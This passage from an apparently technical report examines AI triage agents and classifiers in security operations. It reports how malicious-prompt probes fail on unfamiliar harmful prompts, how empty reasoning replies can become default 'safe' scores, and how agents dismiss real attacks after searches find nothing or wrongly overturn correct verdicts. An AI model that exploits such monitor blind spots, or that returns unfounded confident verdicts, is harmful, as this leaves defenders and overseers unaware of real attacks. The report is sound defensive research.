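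Tsegai and colleagues tested a vote of three investigations on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. The vote missed 54.2% of the attacks, while a single short investigation missed 40.4% and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The two methods also searched differently, so the gap isn't purely an effect of voting. Still, running three investigations didn't make the verdicts reliable.

Code scanning has the same weakness, because agreement between runs doesn't show what is in a file the scanner never received. Suppose a scanner examines a function that puts a user's input into a database query, and another file checks that input first. Without the other file, the scanner may report a vulnerability in all ten runs. It can also miss a real vulnerability in every run if it assumes each time that a check exists somewhere else.

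### A second model

Operators can run a second model that doesn't make all the same mistakes as the first, and treat disagreement between the two as a reason to abstain. As with an ensemble, this check fails when both models make the same mistake, for instance because they receive the same incomplete input.

Leong tested this arrangement on 200 prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the main model and GPT-4.1 as the check. The pair cost $0.24 per 1,000 prompts and took about 1.8 seconds per prompt with the calls run in sequence. It raised no false alarms on the 150 harmless prompts but flagged only one of the 50 harmful ones. The two models gave the harmful prompts similarly high average scores, 0.81 and 0.78, so there was little disagreement to detect.

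The agreement was harmless here because both models were right. If both had rated a new attack at 0.02, they would also have agreed, and the attack would not have been flagged. So while disagreement is a good reason to send a case to an analyst, agreement is weak evidence that the case is safe.

### Detectors of malicious prompts

Researchers have also tried using the model's internal state instead of its answer. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers for each token. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers, for instance to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. It adds little computation and works even if the model would have answered the malicious prompt.

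Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such probes on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were 98.8% to 100% accurate when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, but they caught only 0% to 43% of harmful prompts from two other collections. One probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was 99.4% accurate on familiar prompts and caught none of the harmful prompts from the HarmBench collection. Using a larger model did not prevent the drop. The probes were still 79% to 95% accurate on unfamiliar harmless prompts, so most of the lost accuracy came from missed harmful prompts.

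Three further experiments point to the cause. The first replaced the probes with Naive Bayes, a simple word-counting method that has no access to a language model's internal state. Its accuracy on familiar prompts was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%, so the test collections were evidently easy to tell apart by their wording.

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts but keep the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of it correctly. The probes had learned how the malicious prompts in their training data were phrased.

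The last experiment used harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of them. A security team would probably trigger many such false alarms, since words like "kill", "exploit" and "payload" are common in its ordinary work.

This explains the near-perfect scores. A random split of one collection puts the same phrasing in the training and test sets, so a probe that has learned only the phrasing still scores well. Wang and colleagues report accuracy, not confidence, but a detection rate near zero means the probe classified almost every unfamiliar harmful prompt as harmless. The threshold on the probe's score would have to move a long way to catch these prompts, and nobody could choose the new threshold from the familiar data.

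### An empty reply that becomes a score

A language model can also fail to answer. Reasoning models write hidden reasoning before their visible reply, and operators often limit total tokens to control costs. If the reasoning uses up the limit, the visible reply is empty. The software that reads the reply still needs a number and may fill in a default.

Leong asked three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to rate 100 prompts each, half of them harmful. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of the models returned a valid score, because the limit cut them off before they wrote one. With a limit of 500, two models returned 100 valid scores and the third returned 99, and all three separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

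For o3, Leong also measured how the share of valid scores rises with the limit T, and fitted a curve:

share of valid scores = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (T − T₅₀)))

T₅₀ is the token limit at which half of the replies are valid, and k sets how steeply the share of valid replies rises with the limit. For harmless prompts, T₅₀ was 46 tokens and k was 0.173. For harmful prompts with a string of attack characters at the end, T₅₀ was 117 tokens and k was 0.047. The harmful prompts were also longer, so the experiment can't show whether their content, their length or the extra characters caused the difference.

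A developer who set a limit of 60 tokens could easily miss the problem, because a test on ordinary requests would look nearly normal. According to the fitted curves, o3 would return a valid score for about 92% of the harmless prompts but only 6% of the harmful ones. If the software treated an empty reply as "safe", about 94% of the harmful prompts would pass without a rating.

Leong's own software had the opposite default and scored every empty reply 1.0, the highest risk. In an early screening, 12 of 31 models seemed to rate everything as dangerous, and Leong first suspected that their training had made them overcautious. Retesting nine of the 12 with at least 200 tokens lowered their average score for harmless prompts to 0.0. The study therefore recorded false alarms, whereas a "safe" default would lead to missed attacks.

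Even with a limit of at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini returned no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts. For two other models, the software recorded scores of 5.0 and 1945.0 on a scale that ends at 1 because it extracted the wrong number from the reply. A scanner needs to check that a score exists and lies within its range. If either check fails, it should report "not scored", retry with a larger token limit, and escalate the case if the retry also fails.

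### When an agent's search finds nothing

A triage agent receives an alert, searches the organisation's logs and decides whether to close or escalate the alert. It chooses what evidence to look at, so it can also be wrong because of what it never retrieved. If a search returns nothing, there may have been no suspicious activity, or the agent may have searched the wrong hour, misspelled a username or queried a log that doesn't record that kind of event.

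Tsegai and colleagues studied how often this leads to missed attacks. They replayed logs from a four-day attack scenario through Wazuh, a system that collects logs, raises alerts and lets analysts search both. An agent started from a single alert and had to find any further evidence itself. There were 225 attack alerts and 1,022 benign ones. Of the attack alerts, 126 came from an attacker guessing folder names on a web server and 94 from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites.

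The study compared five established ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides in one pass.
- ReAct makes up to five, and uses each result to choose the next search.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes a vote.
- Self-Refine criticises its own verdict and may revise it.
- Chain-of-Verification writes itself checking questions, answers them and may revise its verdict.

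Depending on the approach, between 97 and 208 of the 225 attack investigations had at least one search that returned no records. The larger problem was investigations in which no search returned any records. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts in that situation, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. Across all five approaches, 211 of the 602 missed attacks came from investigations that retrieved no records.

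These are correlations, and attacks that leave few records may be harder to recognise anyway. But one comparison suggests that the empty searches did matter. On 120 attack alerts for which both agents found records, the results were similar: Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct ended up without records much more often, which helps to explain why its extra searching didn't produce better results.

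The habit is hard to notice from overall accuracy because most alerts are benign. Investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones, so 18.4% of those dismissals closed a real attack. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so closing an alert because the searches found nothing was about as safe as closing one at random.

Asking the agents to review their own work made their verdicts less accurate. With Self-Refine, they corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong. With Chain-of-Verification, they corrected 25 and changed 132 from right to wrong. The agents made 74 of the 95 Self-Refine changes without retrieving any new records, so they were mostly reinterpreting the records they already had.

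Differences between the approaches were more informative, because varying the search strategy can expose errors that three runs of one strategy leave hidden. Together, the five approaches escalated 199 of the 225 attacks, while no single approach caught more than 134. An operator who escalated every alert that any of them flagged would miss 11.6% of the attacks and send about 27% of all alerts to analysts. That is a lot of work for the analysts, and running five investigations per alert is expensive.

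### How AIDA changes the decision

AIDA divides the investigation among four components that share a permanent record of the evidence:

1. The Strategist searches up to five times and then commits to a verdict, citing the evidence for it.
2. The Executor runs the searches. It is ordinary software, and it records separately whether a search found records, ran without finding any, or failed.
3. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and for missing evidence that could change the verdict.
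4. The Judge closes or escalates the alert, or asks for another round of searching, up to a maximum of three rounds.

The Judge should escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of malicious activity. To close one, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing it, and an empty search isn't sufficient by itself.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks, or 3.1%, and sent 230 alerts, or 18.4% of the total, to analysts. Only 12 of those were false alarms. The five other approaches sent between 8.5% and 14.0% of alerts but missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of all alerts, and a perfect system would have sent all of them to analysts, so the other approaches' lower load is not an advantage.

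AIDA also searched more before closing an alert (4.79 searches on average) than before escalating one (2.27), while the other approaches searched about equally often before either decision. Only ten of its attack investigations included a search that returned nothing, but four of those ten ended in a missed attack, so empty results were still a warning sign.

#### Where the improvement came from

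The challenge and the Judge seem to have contributed less than the design suggests. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, each time closing a benign alert that the Strategist had marked for escalation. It never escalated an attack that the Strategist had dismissed, and it never triggered a second round. The large drop in missed attacks must therefore have come from the first stage.

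The Strategist's instructions are a likely reason. Under them, it tries other searches when the first ones find little, and does not treat a lack of related events as evidence that an alert is benign. They also include a note that for scanning attacks, the alert itself may be the only signal. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 92.6% of the attacks, the same share as the complete system, with less than a fifth of the tokens. The complete system raised fewer false alarms, but the difference in F1 (0.952 compared with 0.917) could be due to chance. An operator with a limited budget could reasonably start with the instructions and the evidence record, and add a Judge later if false alarms become a problem.

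The test was also easier than the headline figures suggest. Two of Wazuh's web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. Tsegai and colleagues also tuned the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario. The results are good evidence that agents can dismiss an obvious alert after a search finds nothing, and that better instructions can prevent this, but much weaker evidence that AIDA would recognise a new kind of attack.

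The results were somewhat reassuring in a second scenario with different attacks and 337 alerts, where AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks and raised two false alarms. In the missed attack, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long series of guesses, so the search returned only the original alert rather than the whole series. The Adversary and the Judge accepted this as sufficient, and none of the three agents identified the search as too narrow.

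In the main test, the Adversary rated the strength of its objections from 0 to 1. Its rating was at least 0.8 for all 31 verdicts that the Judge overturned and at most 0.2 for the other 1,216. All 19 of AIDA's final errors, including seven missed attacks, were in the second group. Sending verdicts above a cut-off rating to an analyst would therefore have caught none of the missed attacks, unless the cut-off was low enough to include verdicts the Adversary had hardly disputed.

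Performance depends heavily on the model. With the same instructions on the 300 alerts, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.952, while GPT-OSS 120B reached 0.717 and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.098. An operator who changes the model therefore has to test the whole system again.

Real workloads also contain far fewer attacks. AIDA escalated 12 of 1,022 benign alerts, or about 1.2%. In a SOC where 0.01% of alerts are linked to a true attack, 100,000 alerts would contain ten attacks, and the same rate would add roughly 1,200 false alarms. That may still be an improvement on what analysts receive now, but far fewer than 95% of the escalated alerts would be real.

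### Room for "unknown" and "insufficient evidence"

AIDA cannot return an undecided verdict, because its Judge must label the alert a true or false positive in the last round. The instructions tell the Judge to report a confidence below 0.5 when more evidence would have helped, but the verdict still closes or escalates the alert. Software that reads only the verdict will miss the low confidence.

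An output format can make room for it with two extra verdicts. "Unknown" means that the tool has evidence of what happened but no label fits. "Insufficient evidence" means that the tool can't tell what happened. They call for different responses, because more searching may settle the second but won't give the tool a label it lacks. For the data theft that resembles a backup, a triage agent could use them as follows:

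| What the agent found | Verdict | What the output should include |
|---|---|---|
| The backup program sent the data to its usual server | Benign | The log entry that shows this |
| Regular transfers went to a new address, and no known attack type fits | Unknown | The address, times and amounts |
| The searches ran but returned no records | Insufficient evidence | The search terms and time range |
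| The network log was unavailable | Insufficient evidence | The name of the missing log |

The last two rows have the same verdict but need separate entries in the record, because a wider search might help when a query found nothing, while somebody has to repair a log source that is unavailable.

The format also has to keep these verdicts separate from alerts that can safely be closed. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a multi-agent triage system built partly at the company Fluency Security. The system first labels an alert "actionable" or "non-actionable", then assigns each non-actionable alert to one of four subcategories: suspicious but expected behaviour, a flawed detection rule, faulty data, or "undetermined", which means insufficient evidence. If a SOC automatically closes everything non-actionable, it will close the undetermined alerts together with the false alarms.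 An empty search then has the same effect as in the agents that Tsegai and colleagues studied, but here the format causes it.

Wei and colleagues add some caution by treating an alert as actionable if any part of the system escalates it. They report that the false positive rate fell from 24.9% with a single agent to 14.2%. But they describe this rate as based on alerts wrongly judged non-actionable, which would normally count as missed attacks. Without a clearer definition, the figure is a poor guide to either missed attacks or false alarms.

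### Typed decision models

Restricted output is the main feature of a new group of commercial products, typed decision models. The customer supplies a description of the case and a set of questions with fixed answer types, and the model returns the answers instead of writing text. According to The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026), the company TypeSafe AI released its model Jev on 15 September 2026, and OpenAI opened a public beta of its Decisions API on 6 October. Cribl, a data company, published an open model that customers can run themselves.

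Snowflake, which sells a data platform, documents the format for its own model, Snowflake Decision. A "choice" question selects from a list of options, a "score" question places the case on an ordered scale, and a yes-or-no question returns a probability between 0 and 1. One request can contain several questions. The list can have up to 32 options, so a customer could include both "unknown" and "insufficient evidence", but would have to think to add them.

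The format suits automatic thresholds. In an example from The Hacker News, the model estimates the probability that an alert is benign. The SOC closes the alert above 0.97, escalates it below 0.6 and sends anything in between to an analyst. Jev's low price makes this possible for every alert. At $42 per billion input tokens, it would cost about $100 a year for 450,000 alerts, while AIDA, at $0.109 per alert, would cost about $49,000. AIDA costs more partly because it searches for evidence, whereas a decision model only evaluates the input it is given.

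That limits what calibration can achieve. The Hacker News supports this with data from Intezer, a security company, though the figures need some caution because the article reads as an argument for the deeper investigations that Intezer sells. Intezer scanned the memory of machines behind 82,000 alerts and found about 2,600 active infections. In 51% of these, the machine's security software had already reported the threat as dealt with. A decision model that receives only "malware detected, threat quarantined, low severity" may be right to assign a high probability to "benign", because most alerts with that description are harmless. The description doesn't distinguish the infected machines from the others, so a better-calibrated model would close those alerts too.

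Some vendors claim that these models can't hallucinate, which, as The Hacker News explains, means only that the answer always has the requested type. A tool can still return a correctly formatted "benign, 0.98" for a machine that an attacker controls. Cribl's documentation acknowledges that its model can be overconfident and that its answers depend on the wording of the question and the options. An operator could check for this by asking the same question in two wordings and treating a large difference between the answers as a reason to abstain.

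Most of the published performance claims come from the models' makers. Snowflake says its model scored highest among 72 models on 29 benchmarks, with 57.63 points on a scale adjusted for guessing. Snowflake ran the evaluation itself and had to leave out benchmarks that its interface couldn't handle. The tests cover reasoning, language, retrieval, tool use and creative judgment, so they are weak evidence of how well the model handles security alerts. A quality score also doesn't measure whether answers given with 97% confidence are right 97% of the time.

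Santillana's independent test produced much weaker results. Jev and Microsoft's decision model did little better than chance on network flows, and Jev hardly ever chose "unknown". Analysts rarely triage single flows, though, so the models may do better on alerts written in words. A SOC that adds "insufficient evidence" to its list should first test it on old alerts with the decisive log entries removed, to see whether the model ever selects it.

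## Escalating a case: what the analyst sees, how many cases fit, and what happens meanwhile

A verdict of "unknown" only helps if somebody acts on it in time. The analyst who opens the case needs to know why the tool abstained, what it has already checked and whether the suspicious activity is still going on. The SOC also needs enough analysts to handle the cases, and a rule for what the tool should do until one is free.

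### A report format for abstained cases

The table shows seven completed fields for the data theft from the tenth attack family, with invented figures. The theft began at 22:00, and the tool escalated it at 08:00 the next morning.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Best label | Unknown. The closest known family is DoS. |
| Confidence if the input is familiar | 97% |
| Novelty flag | Yes (score 6, cut-off 3.5) |
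| Reason | The database server opened 600 outbound connections in ten hours, one a minute, and sent about 2 MB in each. It had never contacted this address before 22:00. |
| Missing evidence | No log shows which program opened the connections. The tool has no access to change records, so it can't rule out a new backup provider. |
| Action already taken | At 08:00, the firewall blocked this address for this server. Other traffic continues. |
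| Deadline | 09:00. If nobody has decided by then, the block stays and the on-call lead gets a phone call. |

The confidence field's name needs to say that the score assumes the incident belongs to a class the classifier was trained on. Otherwise, 97% looks like the probability of a DoS attack. The novelty flag next to the score shows the analyst that the assumption doesn't hold for this incident.

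The reason for escalating a case should consist of facts the analyst can check, with links to the log entries. A novelty score of 6 is too abstract to check. A language model can write the reason, but ordinary software should supply the counts and times. The analyst can then start with the missing evidence, for example by calling the database team to find out whether the company has changed its backup provider.

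The deadline depends on the action already taken. By 08:00, the transfer had sent out about 1.2 GB at 120 MB an hour. If the database holds 6 GB, sending the rest would take another 40 hours, so without a block the deadline would have to be much earlier than that. The block stops the transfer to this address, but an attacker can switch to another one. If the transfer was a backup, the company now has no backup running. The one-hour deadline is a judgement about those two risks, and a SOC would set different deadlines for different kinds of cases.

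### How analysts use AI verdicts

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested the company's own agent for sorting emails that employees report as suspicious. The 167 participants were security analysts from outside Microsoft, and each of them labelled 25 real emails as malicious or not malicious. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

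- The control group (52 analysts) got the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, and the emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- The blind group (59) got the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without the verdicts or any mention of AI.

Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a correctly identified malicious email earned four times as many points as a harmless one.

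The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono created some. To make a false "not malicious" verdict, Bono took a phishing email, reversed the agent's verdict and attached a generic explanation from a harmless email. Each analyst's queue contained one of these and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. Bono had told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts are correct.

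Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assuming that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts never see the emails it judges harmless, which the product closes automatically. If 20% of the emails are malicious and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, the factor falls to 3.1. In both cases, Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

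Because the aware group labelled all 25 emails, Bono could also compare how analysts responded to each kind of verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its column shows how analysts judged the same kinds of email unaided.

| Agent's verdict | What Bono measured | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Analyst found the attack | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Analyst called a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |
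| "Not malicious", correct | Analyst called the email harmless | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Analyst missed the attack | 46% | 17% |

The differences for "malicious" verdicts could be due to chance. Analysts also spent 53% more time on malicious emails when they had the agent, so they weren't simply approving those verdicts. They relied much more on "not malicious" verdicts, which made them more accurate when the agent was right. When it was wrong, they missed attacks nearly three times as often as the control group. Each analyst saw only one malicious email that the agent had wrongly cleared, so the percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. Bono had told the aware group to expect one wrong "not malicious" verdict in twenty, and the group got exactly that.

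In the trial, analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had cleared, whereas closing those emails automatically would catch none. Bono nevertheless concludes that analysts gain little from looking at cleared emails, because they will probably agree with the agent anyway. The paper's times are labeled as seconds but only add up as minutes, which makes a review about 1.8 minutes for each non-malicious email. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent again has a precision and recall of 80%. It flags 120 emails and misses 24 attacks. Reviewing the other 880 emails would take about 26 hours and catch 13 of the 24, or about two hours of work for each extra attack found. That may be too long for routine phishing, but it is little time to spend on catching an attack that would take days to clean up.

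Analysts could miss a new attack that the tool confidently calls benign more often than they missed the emails in the trial. Those were phishing emails of a kind that unaided analysts caught 83% of the time, and a new kind of attack is probably harder to recognise. None of the emails carried a novelty flag, so the trial doesn't show how much a flag would offset a reassuring verdict. Until somebody tests that, a cautious design would put "unknown" in the first line whenever the novelty score is above its cut-off, and move "closest match: benign" further down. The reason field could also mislead analysts, since the borrowed explanations were fluent but had no checkable facts, and evidently didn't make the analysts suspicious enough.

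#### Simulated analysts and a survey of real ones

A second paper, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026), uses simulated analysts to compare three ways of displaying confidence. It represents each display by a fixed rule for escalating flows from UNSW-NB15. The baseline rule escalates a flow when its attack probability is at least 50%. The rule for a misleading display requires 70%, because the paper assumes that analysts shown this display would act only on high scores. The rule for the proposed display uses recalibrated probabilities and escalates at 9.1%, where closing and escalating a flow have the same expected loss if a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan to run a study with 40 human participants later.

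With logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the misleading display raised missed attacks from 23,693 to 32,490, and the proposed display lowered them to 2,286. With a random forest, the baseline missed 27,400 attacks, the misleading display 27,509 and the proposed display 77. The random forest's total cost was slightly lower with the misleading display than with the baseline. The proposed display uses a much lower threshold, which should catch more attacks regardless of how analysts read a screen. It also has a safety rule that escalates any flow with a probability between 45% and 55%, but the rule never changes a decision because those flows are already above the 9.1% threshold.

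With logistic regression, the lower threshold added 7,437 false alarms, which would take almost 300 hours to review at 25 an hour. The simulation barely accounts for this workload because the paper assigns each false alarm the same small penalty, as if another analyst were always available.

SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, surveyed 536 cybersecurity and IT professionals about AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*, 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* lists the main complaints as false positives, trouble with new threats and confident answers that turn out to be wrong. AI guidance had misdirected two-thirds of respondents at least once in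 the past year, and 9% more than twenty times. Respondents were comfortable letting AI classify threats, but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack is real.

These are self-reports, so they include only the mistakes people noticed. An analyst who accepted a false "not malicious" verdict and never heard of the attack again would answer that AI hadn't misled them.

### A thousand flags for sixteen attacks

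Suppose a SOC's tools process 100,000 events a day, of which 20 belong to new kinds of attack. The novelty flag catches 80% of the new attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

- real cases: 20 × 0.80 = 16
- false flags: 99,980 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- total: about 1,016 cases, of which 1.6% are real

An analyst who reviews 25 cases an hour would need about 41 hours, or more than five eight-hour shifts, to review one day's flags. That pace is realistic for emails, since Bono's control group took about 57 minutes to review 25. An unfamiliar connection from a database server will usually take longer, so 41 hours is an optimistic estimate. The flag also missed four of the 20 attacks, and the analysts will miss some of the other 16.

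False flags account for nearly all the review work. Lowering their rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut the queue to 116 cases and the review time to under five hours. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% would add only four cases to the queue and leave the thousand false flags in it.

If the team has only ten hours a day for these cases, it can review 250 of the 1,016. Picking at random, it would find about four of the 16 attacks. If a stricter cut-off catches only 60% of new attacks but wrongly flags just 0.1% of other events, the queue contains 12 attacks and 100 false alarms, and the team can review them all in four and a half hours. The stricter cut-off flags fewer attacks, but three times as many reach an analyst. Operators should therefore choose the cut-off based on the team's capacity.

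Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts that nobody ever decides on. It would be 75% for the first queue. They also define a measure of how much analysts' accuracy declines over a shift, which matters here because an analyst would see about 62 false flags for every real case. Analysts cope with overload by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming by severity or relying on the tool's own severity score. Each habit makes new attacks easier to miss, because they have no reliable severity score and tend to resemble whatever caused recent false flags.

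### Shortening the queue

Many false flags share a cause, such as an update that reached hundreds of machines on the same night. Suppose 20 updates caused 800 of the 1,000 false flags. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each update and reviews the remaining 216 cases at the usual pace, the queue takes about 12 hours instead of 41.

Grouping has a risk because one decision covers many cases. If the tool groups flows by similarity, the data theft may end up among 40 nightly backups, and the analyst will approve all 41. It is safer to group cases by an exact shared fact, such as the same file or destination address, and to apply the decision only to cases that share it. An analyst who confirms that the backup provider's address is genuine then approves only traffic to that address.

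A second automatic check can also review the flags before an analyst does. If it clears 90% of the false flags and wrongly clears one of the 16 attacks, 115 cases remain, or less than five hours of work. A triage agent could do this, and AIDA escalated only about 1.2% of the benign alerts in its own test. But the second check needs information that the first didn't have, such as the company's list of approved destinations.

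The queue can get shorter even if the check doesn't work. In Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven’t reached*, Merlin Gillespie of the security company Cybanetix warns that a drop in alerts may only mean the software is suppressing signals. Analysts can review a random sample of the cleared cases, but a small sample will probably miss a rare attack. If one of 901 cleared cases is an attack, a sample of 25 has a 3% chance of including it. Replaying known attacks through the check would be more informative.

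#### A price that rises with the queue

The earlier cost example gave every escalation a price of 2, no matter how busy the analysts were. A more realistic price includes the wait:

price = 2 + 0.5 × (cases in the queue / cases reviewed per hour)

Three analysts who each review 25 cases an hour can handle 75 an hour. With 450 cases in the queue, a new case waits six hours, and the penalty for escalating it rises to 5. If the penalty is still 100 for missing an attack and 10 for wrongly blocking a file, the scanner now escalates files with an attack probability between 5% and 50%, instead of between 2% and 80%. It allows a file at 3% and blocks one at 60% without review.

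That is a reasonable way to ration analysts' attention among familiar files. But an unfamiliar file's 3% estimate may be badly wrong, and a review threshold that rises with workload would let the file through when nobody has time to look at it. Workload should therefore affect only the order in which analysts take unfamiliar cases. They would check a database server before a test laptop, and the tool would keep its restrictions on both until somebody decides.

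#### Flooding

An attacker can flood the review queue with strange but harmless files. If 5,000 of them arrive on the same day as the 1,016 ordinary flags, a team that can review 1,016 cases and picks them at random will find about three of the 16 attacks. Making escalation harder as the queue grows worsens the problem if the rule applies to unfamiliar files, because the flood then causes the system to let more of them through without review.

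Limits per source reduce the damage. If each sender is limited to 50 places a day in the analysts' queue, 5,000 files from one sender take two hours of work instead of 200. The tool has to hold the other 4,950 as a group and show analysts the count. If it released them instead, an attacker could get malware through by sending 50 decoy files first.

The limit should apply to something that is hard to create in bulk. Attackers can create a thousand email addresses in minutes, but a thousand customer accounts with verified payment details take more effort. An attacker who already controls a server can also flood the queue from that server to hide a theft. Analysts should therefore see a varied selection of cases from each source, including those that could do the most damage, rather than just the first 50.

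Floods of alerts can also happen by accident. In March 2023, Microsoft Defender classified many harmless links to Zoom meetings as malicious. Euro Security's *Backdoor in 3CX VoIP software* notes that this flooded security teams with alerts and may have led them to ignore valid ones.

### What happens while a case waits

Until an analyst decides, the tool has to do something with the case. It can allow the activity and keep a log, quarantine a file so that nobody can open it, isolate a machine from the network, or restrict an account or program to part of what it normally does. The expected cost of each option grows with the wait:

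- allow: attack probability × damage per hour × hours
- hold: (1 − attack probability) × disruption per hour × hours

For an unfamiliar case, the first factor is unreliable, so the choice depends mostly on the other two and on whether the action is reversible. An analyst can release a quarantined file in seconds but can't undo the theft of a database.

| Object | If the tool allows it | If the tool blocks it | A reasonable default |
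|---|---|---|---|
| New file from outside | It may run and spread | One person waits for a file | Quarantine, with a safe preview |
| Update to software already in use | It may reach every machine at once | Work may stop, or a security fix arrives late | Hold the update and keep the old version running |
| Employee's cloud account | An intruder can keep copying data | One person can't work | Ask for a new login, and stop bulk downloads and permission changes |
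| Cloud account that runs a service | The same, often with wider access | The service fails for every customer | Block the unusual action only |
| Industrial controller | An attacker may change the process | Operators may lose control of the process | Alert an operator and block new remote connections |

Quarantine is an easy choice for most new files because the delay inconveniences only one person, but the choice is harder for accounts. In the report that Help Net Security covers, Chase Theodos, a threat detection engineer at C3 Integrated Solutions, names account disablement, host isolation and policy changes as actions that current AI systems can't manage reliably, because they struggle to tell malicious behaviour from legitimate but unusual behaviour. A novelty flag doesn't make that distinction either, so a flagged login from a new country at 03:00 may come from an intruder or from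 an employee on a business trip.

Oliver Rochford, a co-author of that report, recommends verdicts with more than two outcomes, and circuit breakers that stop an automated response when confidence drops. The circuit breakers would also need to react to unfamiliar inputs, since confidence can stay high on them.

Official guidance also favours limits on automatic action. In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published guidance on AI agents. The Australian partner, ASD's ACSC (2026), summarises the advice as deploying agents in small steps and limiting them to low-risk tasks. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies want organisations to keep requiring human approval for high-impact actions.

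A request for human approval at 03:00 may wait until 09:00, and an intruder can copy a lot of data in six hours. A SOC can avoid some of these delays by deciding in advance which restrictions are low-impact enough for the tool to apply by itself. Stopping bulk downloads from one employee's account for a few hours probably qualifies. Disabling a payment service's account has a larger impact, so a person should have to approve it, and the SOC needs somebody on call who can.

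#### Industrial control

Operational technology (OT) means the systems that control physical processes, such as those in a water treatment plant or a power station. A mistaken block in these systems can injure people. For example, a tool that isolates a controller because of unfamiliar traffic may also cut off the operator who is trying to lower the pressure in a tank.

The main official document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, by CISA and ASD's ACSC with seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. NSA (2025), one of the seven, announced it on 3 December 2025. It covers all uses of AI in OT, from predicting equipment failures to detecting attacks, and several of its recommendations apply directly to unfamiliar cases:

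- Operators should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision, since problems can escalate before anyone notices them.
- They should set thresholds at which a plant falls back to a system without AI, for instance when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety limits.
- Every process that uses AI needs a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control.
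- Operators should know how often the tool raises false alarms, and how that compares with the base rate of real events.

The guidance adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. It also treats false alarms as a safety problem because they distract operators and can cause unnecessary downtime. A SOC that sent all 1,000 daily false flags to a control room would create a hazard.

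Falling back to manual control only works if people can still run the plant by hand. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills, and recommend training staff to check an AI's output against other sources, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. They also recommend that the plant send data out to the AI system without giving it a standing connection back in. A security tool set up this way can still raise an alarm about a strange command, but it can't stop a pump by mistake.

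The guidance gives no numbers for these thresholds, which is understandable because plants differ so much. It also doesn't specify who decides during an attack, when the plant's engineers may want to keep running a machine that the security team wants to disconnect. The deadline field in an escalation report could settle part of this in advance by naming the engineer who must agree before the tool or the SOC disconnects anything.

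### Warnings about 3CX

In March 2023, attackers hid malicious code in an update to a desktop phone app from 3CX, a company with more than 600,000 business customers. TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reports that SentinelOne, a security product that monitors how programs behave, detected a spike in suspicious activity from the app on 22 March. The product then automatically blocked the app for about a week.

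Customers posted the alerts on 3CX's forum the same day. The alerts included good reasons for suspicion, such as code injected into the memory of other programs. But the app came from its usual maker and had a valid signature, so many customers assumed the alerts were false alarms. According to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*, they wrote exceptions that let the app run. 3CX's support team replied on 28 March and told customers to contact SentinelOne.

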